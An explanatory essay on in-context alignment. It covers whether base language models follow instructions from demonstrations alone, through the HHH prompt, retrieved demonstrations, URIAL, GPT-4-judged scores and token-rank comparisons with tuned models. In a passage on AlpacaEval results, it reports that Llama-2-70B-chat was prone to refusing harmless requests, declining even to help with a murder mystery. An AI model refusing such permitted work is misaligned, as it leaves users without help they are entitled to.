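# In-context learning of human preferences, and whether base models understand instructions without training

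## Base models, demonstrations and what it could mean to understand an instruction

A base model is a language model trained only to predict how a text continues. The assistants that people chat with are tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further until it behaves as an assistant. This further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers have also tried in-context alignment, which leaves the weights unchanged. They put some text before the user's question, usually a few example questions with good answers, and the base model then answers much as an assistant would. Each example in the prompt is called a demonstration.

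Researchers agree that the method works to some degree but disagree about why. The base model may have been able to follow instructions all along and only needed a hint that it was being given one. Or it may just copy the way of answering shown in the demonstrations, which would leave open whether it understands instructions. Most of the foundational experiments used models released between 2021 and 2024.

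### Next-token training, and what becomes of a question

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. During pre-training the model goes through a very large body of text, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it minimises

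$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This formula does not distinguish requests from replies. The text comes mostly from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published pre-training collection of three trillion tokens, comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

How a base model is likely to continue a question depends on where questions of that kind tend to appear. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) points out that a web page may list a question alongside related questions without answering any of them, so a model trained on such pages may well continue a question with more questions. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways base models tend to respond to a question: they repeat it, invent further questions, add background to it, or answer it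 incoherently or unhelpfully. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was known for such responses. Fortune (2022) reported that when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well begin writing similar phrases.

These outputs are reasonable by the standard of the model's training, since a worksheet of essay topics would continue the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the problem as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

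The failure has two possible causes, though, and the output alone is not enough to tell them apart. The model may be unable to do what the request asks, or it may be able to but have no basis for predicting that the next few lines will fulfil the request. Much of the later argument depends on which explanation is correct.

### Changing the weights and changing the prompt

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is further training of a base model on pairs of instructions and good answers. The model usually still learns to predict the next token, but from data in which an answer reliably follows each instruction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) generally comes afterwards. People compare several outputs and mark the ones they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on those judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language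 model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT is GPT-3 after both stages, with the same architecture. Human labellers preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few demonstrations.

The usual view is that base models need fine-tuning before they can be used in conversation, because they struggle to follow instructions directly from a prompt (*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, 2024).

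In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 made it famous on tasks such as classification, and in-context alignment extends it to open-ended requests. If $q$ is the user's question, $r$ the response and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ the demonstrations, the two routes to an assistant look like this:

$$\text{tuning: } r \sim p_{\theta'}(\,\cdot \mid q) \qquad\qquad \text{in-context alignment: } r \sim p_{\theta}(\,\cdot \mid d_1, \dots, d_k, q)$$

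Tuning replaces the model's weights $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$, while in-context alignment keeps $\theta$ and lengthens the input. For each question, Han searched a store of about 9,700 question-and-answer pairs and used the closest matches as demonstrations, about nine on average. Lin and colleagues used one fixed prompt, URIAL, for every question. It contains a system prompt (an opening passage that states how the assistant should behave) and three demonstrations.

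In-context learning leaves a model's weights unchanged, so whatever the model does with demonstrations, its weights were already capable of producing given that prompt. This doesn't show that the model could do the same without the demonstrations, because a prompt also carries information, and a long enough one could contain the answer. Experiments are needed to determine how much the prompt contributes and what kind of information it provides.

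### One question, three prompts

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) give a small demonstration of how sharply the prompt can change a base model's behaviour. They asked "Who are you?" in three ways to Llama-2-7B, the smallest base model in a family that Meta released in 2023.

Given only the question, the model continued with "What do you do? What do you want?" and then drifted into the voice of a woman in her twenties trying to figure out what she wants. When the same question was wrapped in ChatML, the model wrote, "I am the assistant of the user." ChatML is a format developers commonly use when tuning chat models. It labels each stretch of text as the user's or the assistant's and uses special markers to show where each begins and ends. When a system prompt was also added telling the model that it was a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, it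 replied, "I am a helpful, respectful and honest assistant."

Huang and colleagues were surprised, and concluded that with the chat layout the model "understands and responds appropriately". A more sceptical reading is that the model mostly reused its prompt, which already contained almost every content word in the two good answers. The layout includes the labels for user and assistant, and the last answer is the system prompt with "you are" changed to "I am". That change is some evidence of understanding, since pure copying would have kept the "you", but dialogue of every sort in the pre-training text also follows "you are" with "I am". The model also did not stop by itself when the answer was complete, and the researchers cut its output at the end marker.

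None of these three prompts contained a demonstration, so a conversational layout alone can get a base model to reply rather than drift. This example uses only one question and one small model, so it illustrates the effect but does not measure it.

### The claim at issue, and what the scores measure

Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that recent studies have aligned language models with human preferences through demonstrations, which indicates that models can comprehend human instructions "without requiring parameter adjustments". They start from this claim and test how far it applies.

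In these studies, "aligned with human preferences" mostly means that a model judge, rather than a person, gave the answers high scores. A model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to grade other models' answers, because it costs far less than human graders. Han had GPT-4 pick the better of two answers to the same question. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, score the same six qualities.

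Model judges track human opinion fairly well. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of how little training an assistant needs, checked this on 50 comparisons, giving half credit when only one of the two graders called a tie. Crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time. But both kinds of grader judge partly on how an answer looks. Lin and colleagues warn that a single overall rating may favour longer and more polite answers, so they use six separate ratings. Two of these, clarity and engagement, still depend largely on manner, and a model could score well on both by picking up the tone of its demonstrations.

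Two tests recur in the literature, and they differ in whether a judge scores the answers. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, and a model judge scores each turn from 1 to 10. The second turn follows up on the first, so it tests whether a model can keep track of a conversation. IFEval instead uses a program to check whether a model followed the instructions in its 541 prompts, such as a word limit or a required format. It reports the share of individual instructions followed and the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. Each share has a strict version and a loose version, which ignores superficial additions such as an introductory line. An appealing answer that exceeds the word limit fails on IFEval, even though a judge might have scored it highly.

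### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The theoretical basis for in-context alignment is a conjecture that Zhou and colleagues called the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pre-training text contains many ways of writing, such as forum quarrels, recipes, exam papers and patient explanations, and on this view tuning mainly selects which of them the model uses. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of training examples should be enough. In-context alignment extends this reasoning: if only a choice of format remains to be conveyed, a few examples in the prompt might convey it without any training.

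The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) objects that it leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined. As a result, supporters have defended it with quite different arguments: that few training examples suffice, that few parameters need to change, or that a good prompt is enough. Critics have taken it to imply that performance should level off after very little tuning, and have shown that on many tasks it does not.

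The superficial alignment hypothesis leaves unclear whether following an instruction is a capability or a format. If it is a capability, the hypothesis implies that base models have it before any tuning. If answering in the style of someone who follows instructions is one of the formats, a model could adopt that format and still be poor at doing what it is told.

### Two readings of the same success

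On the elicitation reading, demonstrations bring out an ability to follow instructions that the base model already has. The best argument for this reading is that the pre-training text is full of requests that somebody then fulfils, and a model cannot predict such text well unless it has learned how an answer depends on its question. Zhou and colleagues took 750 of their 1,000 training examples from ordinary websites, and found answers on Stack Exchange and wikiHow close enough to the behaviour of a good assistant that they could collect them automatically. A bare question does not show the model that it is on a page where questions get answered, but demonstrations do. The URIAL prompt is also too short, at 671 words, to teach a model to write letters, explain chemistry and plan a holiday, so the ability to do these things on request must come from the weights. Lin and colleagues conclude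 that base models have "already acquired adequate knowledge to follow instructions".

On the imitation reading, demonstrations give the model a style to copy and show little about how well it understands instructions. This reading is compatible with nearly everything in the previous paragraph, including the point that the facts and fluent prose come from pre-training. A next-token predictor stays on the topic of the preceding text, so a question about renewable energy followed by the word "Answer" will produce sentences about renewable energy. If the model also copies a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary from the demonstrations, the result will please a judge even though the model has followed no instruction more specific than "write about this".

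Small details of wording in the demonstrations affect how a model responds to other prompts. In one demonstration used by Huang and colleagues, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money. GPT-4's answer expressed regret and gave advice but never refused outright. When they added a single sentence of refusal, the average safety score of Llama-2-13B on 100 other prompts rose from 3.84 to 4.36 out of 5. An adherent of the elicitation reading would say that the model inferred from the sentence what sort of assistant to be. That is a fair reply, so a change in behaviour after a change in the prompt is seldom enough to decide between the elicitation reading and its rivals.

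### Three senses of "understand"

Part of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. Saying that a base model understands an instruction may only mean that it gives a fitting answer, such as "I am the assistant of the user" in response to "Who are you?". Model judges mostly measure understanding in this sense, and on both readings, base models with demonstrations often have it.

A stricter sense of understanding requires the model to meet a demand that no demonstration showed. One test prompt in Han's experiments asked for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each. Han's search retrieved demonstrations about poems or about elements, but none about both. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 still produced a rhyming poem about the elements in one attempt, though in another it just listed the ten names. In the poem, the model did more than copy a demonstration,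 because it combined two things it had seen only separately. But it spent two lines on nearly every element, missing the one-line requirement, which a program could have checked. Whether this counts as understanding depends on how strict the standard is, and one poem is not enough to show how often the model combines demonstrations this way or misses such requirements.

In the strictest of the three senses, a model understands an instruction if it responds to what the instruction means rather than how it is worded. Testing this requires sets of prompts in which wording and meaning vary separately. "Name three rivers in France" and "Three French rivers, please" ask for the same thing in different words, while "Name three rivers outside France" is worded much like the first but asks for something else. A model that responds to meaning should treat the first two alike and change its answer for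 the third. Tuned models also make mistakes on such sets, so the fair comparison is between a base model with demonstrations and a tuned model made from the same base.

Some people want "understand" to mean more than any pattern of behaviour. Barolo writes that language models have mapped the statistical distribution of language but have not understood a single word of their training text in the way a human reader understands a sentence. He offers this as a caution to researchers who too readily trust how models come across in conversation, and does not argue it at length. If he is right, his claim applies equally to tuned and base models, so it cannot settle whether tuning adds an ability to follow instructions. Researchers can at least use the three behavioural senses of "understand" to distinguish the two kinds of model.

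### What each reading predicts

The readings predict different results when the demonstrations stop being a good guide to the answer. However, each can be defended against unfavourable results. If a base model fails, someone who holds the elicitation reading can always say that a better prompt would have brought out the ability. If it succeeds at something new, someone who holds the imitation reading can suppose that the pre-training text contained something similar to copy. The predictions below are for versions of the readings that evidence could count against.

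Style complicates two of the tests. If the demonstrations contain false or irrelevant answers in a pleasant style, the style can carry over on either reading, and a judge who rewards tone may notice no difference, so someone has to check the content. Adding demonstrations raises the same difficulty, because the model needs only a few examples to pick up a tone, and the effect of tone on the score will level off early on either reading. That test therefore has to check whether the model also improves on demands that the new demonstrations do not cover.

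| Situation | Elicitation reading | Imitation reading |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations have the wrong content | The model still answers the question correctly, from its own knowledge | The style survives, and answers become wrong or stray from the question as the demonstrations do |
| The request contains a demand that was never demonstrated | The model meets it about as often as a tuned model made from the same base | The model answers in the demonstrated style and often misses the demand |
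| The conversation goes on after single-turn demonstrations | Later answers are nearly as good as the first | Later answers get worse, because no demonstration shows a reply that depends on an earlier one |
| The prompt contains more demonstrations | Gains stop after a few, for every kind of request | Tone stops improving after a few, and other demands improve only where the new demonstrations show them |

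## Early prompts that turned base models into assistants, and how their answers were rated

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a prompt alone could take a base model towards being a good assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they placed fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. They meant this as a baseline for judging more expensive methods. In their tests, as in later work, it was hard to tell whether a prompt had improved what the model did or mostly how it sounded.

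### Fourteen invented conversations

*HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, posted on GitHub by jareddk, gives the text of the prompt (HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless). It opens by describing the assistant as polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable". In the conversations that follow, one user asks whether salting pasta water matters, another wants bullet points turned into an essay and then revised, and a third has had a tingling hand for three weeks. The assistant often checks what the user means before it answers. When a user brings up the 1996 election in Bangladesh, it first suggests looking it up. Most of the conversations have several turns, so the prompt also includes replies that depend on earlier ones. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much polishing, before they had built any tests, and they included no example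 of the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

For the main test, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 queries, each with a better and a worse response. Roughly fifty concerned helpfulness, fifty honesty, fifty harmlessness and the rest other behaviour. The models did not have to write anything. For a query $q$ and a response $a$, the researchers calculated

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)},$$

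which measures how much more probable the response becomes when the query precedes it. A model got an item right if the better response had the higher value. The researchers ran the test on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (a parameter is a single weight). The prompt raised accuracy, and it also made accuracy improve faster with model size.

Accuracy also rose on the harmlessness items, although the conversations contained no refusals for the models to copy. This supports the elicitation reading. The honesty items are weaker evidence because, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, they partly measured a preference for expressions of humility. The conversations are full of such expressions, so a model could have improved on those items just by picking up the assistant's modest tone.

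The researchers also measured toxicity. They gave the models the openings of 1,000 sentences, half of them labelled toxic, and had a classifier score the continuations. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity seemed to fall with model size when the prompt was included. However, besides the fourteen conversations, the prompted models also received a request to complete each sentence in a non-toxic way, whereas the unprompted models received only the opening. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the larger models following that request rather than from the conversations. Prompted models also tended to write the user's next message, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!", and these invented thanks lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt did. The researchers had to block them to get a usable measurement.

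Human contractors then chatted with pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses each time, in about 6,000 comparisons. Every model had at least one example conversation in its prompt, because a model without any would probably not have kept to the dialogue format. The comparisons therefore don't measure how much people prefer a prompted model to an unprompted one. The length of the prompt mattered little. With a single example conversation, the 13-billion-parameter model won 44% of comparisons against the same model with all fourteen, and the 52-billion-parameter model won 47%. Both readings predict that gains in tone would level off this early.

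The contractors barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from the 52-billion-parameter one. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two were equally capable. They attributed the result to the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

Askell and colleagues, who wrote the prompt, suspected that prompting might only get a model to imitate some blend of what it saw in training. They also worried about "an honest-seeming facade", for instance an assistant that implies it can book a flight. Their concerns are an early version of the imitation reading.

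### Training the prompt's effect into the weights

The prompt took up most of the 8,192 tokens that the models could process at once. To get its effect without paying that price each time, Askell and colleagues trained the models to behave as though the prompt were there, a method they call context distillation. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training, the method minimises

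$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the new model makes the same predictions without the prompt as the old model made with it.

Context distillation aims to make a model behave as if it had just read the prompt, whereas ordinary training on the prompt's text teaches the model that such text is common. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has just read the list will predict 64 next. A model trained on the list will continue a similar list confidently once it is given a few numbers, but the training doesn't lead it to begin with 64.

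The researchers put the prompt before a mixture of ordinary pre-training text and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. At each position they recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most probable tokens and their probabilities, then trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests. The contractors slightly preferred the prompted model, choosing it about 53% of the time.

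The largest model in effect learned from itself, so its result shows that a tuned model's assistant-like behaviour can come entirely from a prompt whose effect has been trained into the weights. This does not show that instruction tuning or RLHF usually does only this, because those methods train on thousands of answers or judgements that the base model did not produce, and they could well add something that no prompt of this length would.

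### Demonstrations chosen for each question

The fourteen conversations were the same for every user. In 2023, Han instead gave Llama-2 demonstrations that resembled each new question. A retrieval model represented every question as a list of numbers, so that questions on similar subjects were close together. Han added the nearest questions and their answers to the prompt, up to 3,000 tokens, with the closest match last, just before the user's question.

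The answers in this store came from GPT-3.5-turbo, a tuned OpenAI model that Han chose partly because he wanted answers in a consistent style. The demonstrations therefore showed how one particular assistant writes. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, judged the results by comparing Llama-2's answer to each of 300 test questions with one from text-davinci-003, an older tuned OpenAI model.

With no demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter base model won 11.4% of the comparisons. With retrieved demonstrations it won 78.4%, against 84.1% for Llama-2-chat, Meta's tuned model of the same size. When Han picked demonstrations at random from the store, the base model won 62.9%, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on matching the demonstrations to the question. Han concluded that demonstrations should be chosen to fit the question, and the remaining 15 points support him. But nearly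 any exchange with GPT-3.5-turbo could have supplied most of what the prompt provided, such as a consistent style or the bare information that an answer should follow a question.

The base model with demonstrations also did slightly better than Guanaco, a tuned model of the same size trained on about 9,000 examples, which won 76.9%. The prompted model had an advantage, because Guanaco was built on the older Llama-1. When Han gave the Llama-1 base model demonstrations, it won only 36.7%. Llama-1 could take in less text and had room for only about three demonstrations, so this comparison is also imperfect, but it shows that the quality of the base model accounts for some of the apparent success.

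When asked for a brutal roast full of swearing, the 13-billion-parameter model politely declined in one attempt and told the user to go back to the basement in another. In the demonstrations retrieved for this request, GPT-3.5-turbo had declined to tell a dirty joke and to help curse somebody, but had agreed to act as a cat and as a computer terminal. Han suspected that the base model was picking up both patterns, refusal and compliance. If so, its answer depended on which demonstration it happened to follow rather than on a consistent rule for what to refuse.

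### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues returned to a fixed prompt but paid much more attention to style. They had noticed that people often disliked a base model's answers even when the facts were right, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote more attractively. Their token-by-token comparison of base and tuned models also suggested that tuning mostly affects stylistic words. Their method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), uses three demonstrations that share a distinctive style.

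The system prompt is adapted from Llama-2-chat's. It says that queries and answers will appear under separate headings. It then tells the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, to avoid fake or harmful content, and to give well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone. It also says the model may decline to discuss some controversial topics.

In one of the three demonstrations, a user wants to know the best way to torture a friend who stole money. In another, the model plays a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The third is about common types of renewable energy and shows the restyling most clearly. A plain demonstration would answer with a bare list: "Solar energy, wind energy, hydropower, geothermal energy, biomass energy." URIAL's answer opens with "Hello! Absolutely", gives each source a number, a name and a sentence or two of explanation,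 and ends by summing up and inviting more questions. The detective answer is structured the same way. The answer about torture has no list. It expresses sympathy, declines the request, suggests talking to someone or going to the police, and ends with a reminder that violence has serious consequences for everyone involved.

The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long. Because it never changes, a computer can process it once and reuse the result for every user, whereas it has to process retrieved demonstrations anew for each question. Lin and colleagues also tried a 543-token version with only the renewable-energy demonstration and a 2,026-token version with eight demonstrations.

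### A thousand questions and six ratings

Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with other prompts and with tuned models on 1,000 test items they assembled from existing collections. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests on every aspect except safety. ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to the other 200, which were harmful requests. Each rating is out of 5, and the overall average weights the six aspects equally.

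| Model and prompt | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, template only | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain demonstrations | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrieved demonstrations | 3.98 | 4.52 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 3.72 | 157 |
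| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (tuned) | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 | 247 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.89 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.63 | 186 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 4.36 | 4.87 | 4.29 | 3.89 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.44 | 155 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 | 171 |
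| Llama-2-70B-chat (tuned) | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 258 |

The template in the first row only marks where the query ends and the answer begins, yet with it Llama-2-7B got a roughly neutral score for helpfulness. The average rose from 2.90 to 3.18 with three plain demonstrations, to 3.72 with three retrieved ones, and to 4.33 with URIAL, close to the tuned chat model's 4.47. With URIAL, the two stronger base models outscored their tuned versions, Mistral-7B by 4.63 to 4.44 and Llama-2-70B by 4.74 to 4.67.

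Lin and colleagues retrieved demonstrations by Han's method, but used three per question where Han had used about nine. Relevant demonstrations worked better than random ones in Han's experiments, while in Lin and colleagues' study three fixed demonstrations on unrelated subjects beat three relevant ones. The results are compatible because all of Han's demonstrations came from one assistant with one style. Lin and colleagues changed the style as well as the subject, and the style seems to have mattered more.

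Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning a strong base model may be less crucial than people had believed, at least for the kinds of request in their test. They still expected coding, mathematics and interactive agents to need tuning. However, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that, on other tests, tuned models outperform URIAL in most cases.

### What separates URIAL from plain demonstrations

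The rise from 3.18 to 4.33 may not be due to style alone, because URIAL both restyles the plain prompt's answers and adds a system prompt. Lin and colleagues' table of scores has no row for either change alone. AI2, where most of the team worked, lists a version with only the system prompt among the project's released files, but gives no score for it there. Huang and colleagues later varied the parts of such a prompt separately and found that the demonstrations mattered most.

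Much of URIAL's advantage comes from the safety rating. Plain and retrieved demonstrations did little to stop Llama-2-7B from complying with harmful requests, and scored 1.97 and 2.17 for safety. URIAL, whose prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content and an example of a refusal, scored 4.29. The averages over the other five aspects are 4.03 for retrieved demonstrations, 4.34 for URIAL and 4.36 for the chat model. Excluding safety therefore cuts URIAL's lead over retrieved demonstrations from 0.62 to about 0.3, and nearly closes its gap with the chat model.

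One of the safety results is hard to explain as copying. Lin and colleagues cut the prompt to the system prompt and the renewable-energy demonstration, which left no example of a refusal. Llama-2-70B still scored 4.88 on safety, compared with 1.50 with the template only, and it responded safely to most of the 200 harmful requests. It may have followed the system prompt's rule against harmful content, or it may have inferred from the prompt's overall manner that this sort of assistant refuses such requests. Either way, it produced a behaviour that no demonstration had shown, much as Askell and colleagues' models had done on the harmlessness items.

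The choice of demonstrations mattered little. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with one set of three and 4.64 with another. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from three to eight, including another safety example, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but every other score fell slightly.

### How far the judge rewards manner

URIAL's system prompt describes almost exactly the qualities that GPT-4, the judge, was told to rate. It tells the model to give well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone. GPT-4's instructions define clarity by how well structured an answer is and depth by how detailed it is, and they list engagement as a separate aspect. A model that follows this prompt will score well, and in a sense it deserves to, because it has followed instructions. But the plain demonstrations contained no such hints, so the comparison between the two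 prompts was uneven.

The factuality scores suggest that style also affected ratings meant to measure content. URIAL raised Llama-2-7B's factuality score from 3.56 to 4.16, though the prompt contains no facts that would help with most of the 800 requests. Fuller answers may have made better use of what the model already knew, which would fit the elicitation reading, or GPT-4 may have given some credit for sounding like a careful source. The scores cannot separate these explanations, but having the judge rate the same content in both plain and restyled form could.

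In one of Lin and colleagues' own examples, GPT-4, acting as the judge, scored a repetitive list generously. A user wanted a creative twist for a murder mystery, and Llama-2-70B with URIAL produced ten numbered ideas. The last six were little more than variations on one sentence, in which the killer turns out to be someone previously considered dead, a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. Revealing a suspect as the killer is not much of a twist. GPT-4 gave the answer 5 out of 5 on every aspect and praised its "10 unique ideas".

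In another example, Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name and wrongly replied that it had not. GPT-4, the judge, gave the reply 5 for clarity but 1 for both factuality and helpfulness. The base model with URIAL correctly named Meta and scored 5 on all three. GPT-4 can therefore rate clarity separately from content when the error is plain and the question has a short answer.

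A preference for longer answers, which Lin and colleagues suspected in earlier tests, does not explain their own main results. Llama-2-70B-chat's answers averaged 258 words and still scored lower than those of the base model with URIAL, which averaged 171. Llama-2-7B's answers were nearly twice as long with only a template as with plain demonstrations, but scored lower. Length may have helped URIAL where its answers were longer, as with Mistral-7B, but there the gap was only about 30 words.

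AI2 also published direct comparisons on the AlpacaEval questions, one of the sources of the 1,000-item test. For each aspect, they give the percentage of questions on which the base model with URIAL won and lost against the tuned model. The rest were ties.

| Aspect | Llama-2-7B: won / lost | Mistral-7B: won / lost | Llama-2-70B: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.1 / 37.0 | 31.9 / 29.2 | 35.3 / 22.5 |
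| Clarity | 34.5 / 24.7 | 22.4 / 17.0 | 19.8 / 11.7 |
| Depth | 48.3 / 41.0 | 42.6 / 37.8 | 48.2 / 36.3 |
| Engagement | 42.9 / 33.0 | 35.9 / 32.4 | 36.0 / 24.6 |
| Factuality | 15.8 / 17.6 | 12.3 / 14.7 | 9.4 / 9.4 |

URIAL won more often than it lost on clarity, depth and engagement for all three base models, but it had no lead on factuality for any of them. One would expect this if URIAL's advantage lay mostly in presentation. URIAL also led on helpfulness, by a wide margin with Llama-2-70B, but this result is harder to interpret. It could reflect better answers, since Lin and colleagues found the 70B chat model prone to refusing harmless requests (it declined to help with the murder mystery at all), or it could also reflect presentation.

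### What human graders made of the answers

Lin and colleagues used human annotators to check GPT-4's judgments in two ways. Annotators read a sample of its explanations and approved 94.1% of them. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because an explanation can sound reasonable even to someone who would have given a different score. Annotators also compared pairs of answers themselves, and their choices agreed with GPT-4's 87.8% of the time.

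In the most direct comparison, annotators saw answers to 100 of the test questions from the base model with URIAL and from its tuned counterpart, and chose the better one or called a tie. They preferred Mistral-7B with URIAL in 20.0% of cases and Mistral-7B-Instruct in 8.9%, and called the other 71.1% ties. For Llama-2-70B, they preferred the base model with URIAL in 16.5% of cases and the chat model in 8.4%, and called 75.1% ties.

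The 87.8% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because so many pairs were ties. A judge can agree with people on most of the ties and still be unreliable on the pairs where the answers differ in quality. Those pairs make up only 25% to 29% of the total, which is also a small basis for saying that URIAL beats tuning. Some ties were to be expected, since about a fifth of the test consists of harmful requests, on which all four of these systems scored close to the maximum.

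The ties are still the strongest evidence here for in-context alignment. In about nine cases out of ten, people found the untuned model's answer at least as good as the tuned model's. With a prompt of 1,011 tokens, strong base models of 2023 could answer ordinary single questions well enough that people usually saw no difference in quality from a tuned model's answers. But a friendly opening and a tidy list sway people's ratings as much as GPT-4's, and someone comparing two fluent answers side by side may not check every claim or whether every condition was met.

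## Comparing the outputs of base models and tuned models

Ratings depend on a judge's preferences, so some researchers compare the text directly. Before designing URIAL, Lin and colleagues checked how often a base model would have chosen the same token as its tuned version at each step of the tuned version's response. The two mostly agreed, and the researchers took this as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the base model was given the tuned model's preceding text at every step, which makes the agreement harder to interpret.

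### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

The tuned model goes first. It receives a question $q$ and writes a complete answer $o_1, \dots, o_T$, picking its most probable token every time. The researchers then work through that answer one position at a time. At position $t$ they give the base model the question and the first $t-1$ tokens of the answer, sort all possible next tokens by the probability the base model assigns them, and record where the tuned model's choice stands:

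$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

A position is unshifted if the rank $\eta_t$ is 1, meaning both models have the same top token. It is marginal if $\eta_t$ is 2 or 3, and shifted if $\eta_t$ is greater than 3, in which case the base model would have been unlikely to write that token.

Lin and colleagues did this for 1,000 questions with Llama-2-7B and its chat version. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. For three pairs of models of this size, they give the shifted share as 5% to 7%, slightly lower than this average.

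Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here" and "Remember", or part of warnings and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual content tended to be in unshifted tokens. In one answer, the base model ranked "Chihuahua" first, and did the same for most of the details about the dog's weight and length. The two models' predictions also became more similar as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and by the end of an answer the base model could give it a probability close to 1.

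The two models' inputs differed slightly. The chat model received its official layout and a long system prompt about safety, while the base model received a bare template with headings for the query and the answer. Some of the differences in output may therefore come from the system prompt rather than from tuning. The template may also have made the outputs more alike, because it signalled to the base model that an answer should follow.

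Rank is also a crude measure of how much a difference matters. When asked who created Superman, the chat model called the creators "two American comic book artists and writers". At the word "artists", it gave a probability of 48% to "artists" and 45% to "writers". The base model gave 58% to "writers" and 13% to "artists", which ranked third. The position therefore counts as marginal, though either word leads to much the same sentence.

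### What agreement on a shared text can hide

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the tuned model begins, "I'm sorry, but I cannot". The base model might have begun with the first step of the instructions, so it may rank "sorry" and "cannot" low. Once those words are in its input, the most likely continuation is the rest of a refusal, and the base model will rank most of those tokens highly. At the average rate of 7.8%, a 200-token answer contains about 16 shifted tokens. Two or three early ones can determine whether the model refuses or complies, while the roughly 184 unshifted tokens still count as agreement. In Lin and colleagues' ratings, this same pair of models scored far apart on safety when the base model had only a template.

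On harmless questions, too, the base model would soon diverge from the tuned model's answer. Its top-ranked token differs from the tuned model's at 22.3% of positions, or about 45 in a 200-token answer. If these were spread evenly, the first would come at around the fourth or fifth token, and it probably comes sooner because disagreement is greatest at the start. Many of the differences are as minor as "writers" for "artists", but after the first one the base model would be writing a different text, which the token method doesn't cover.

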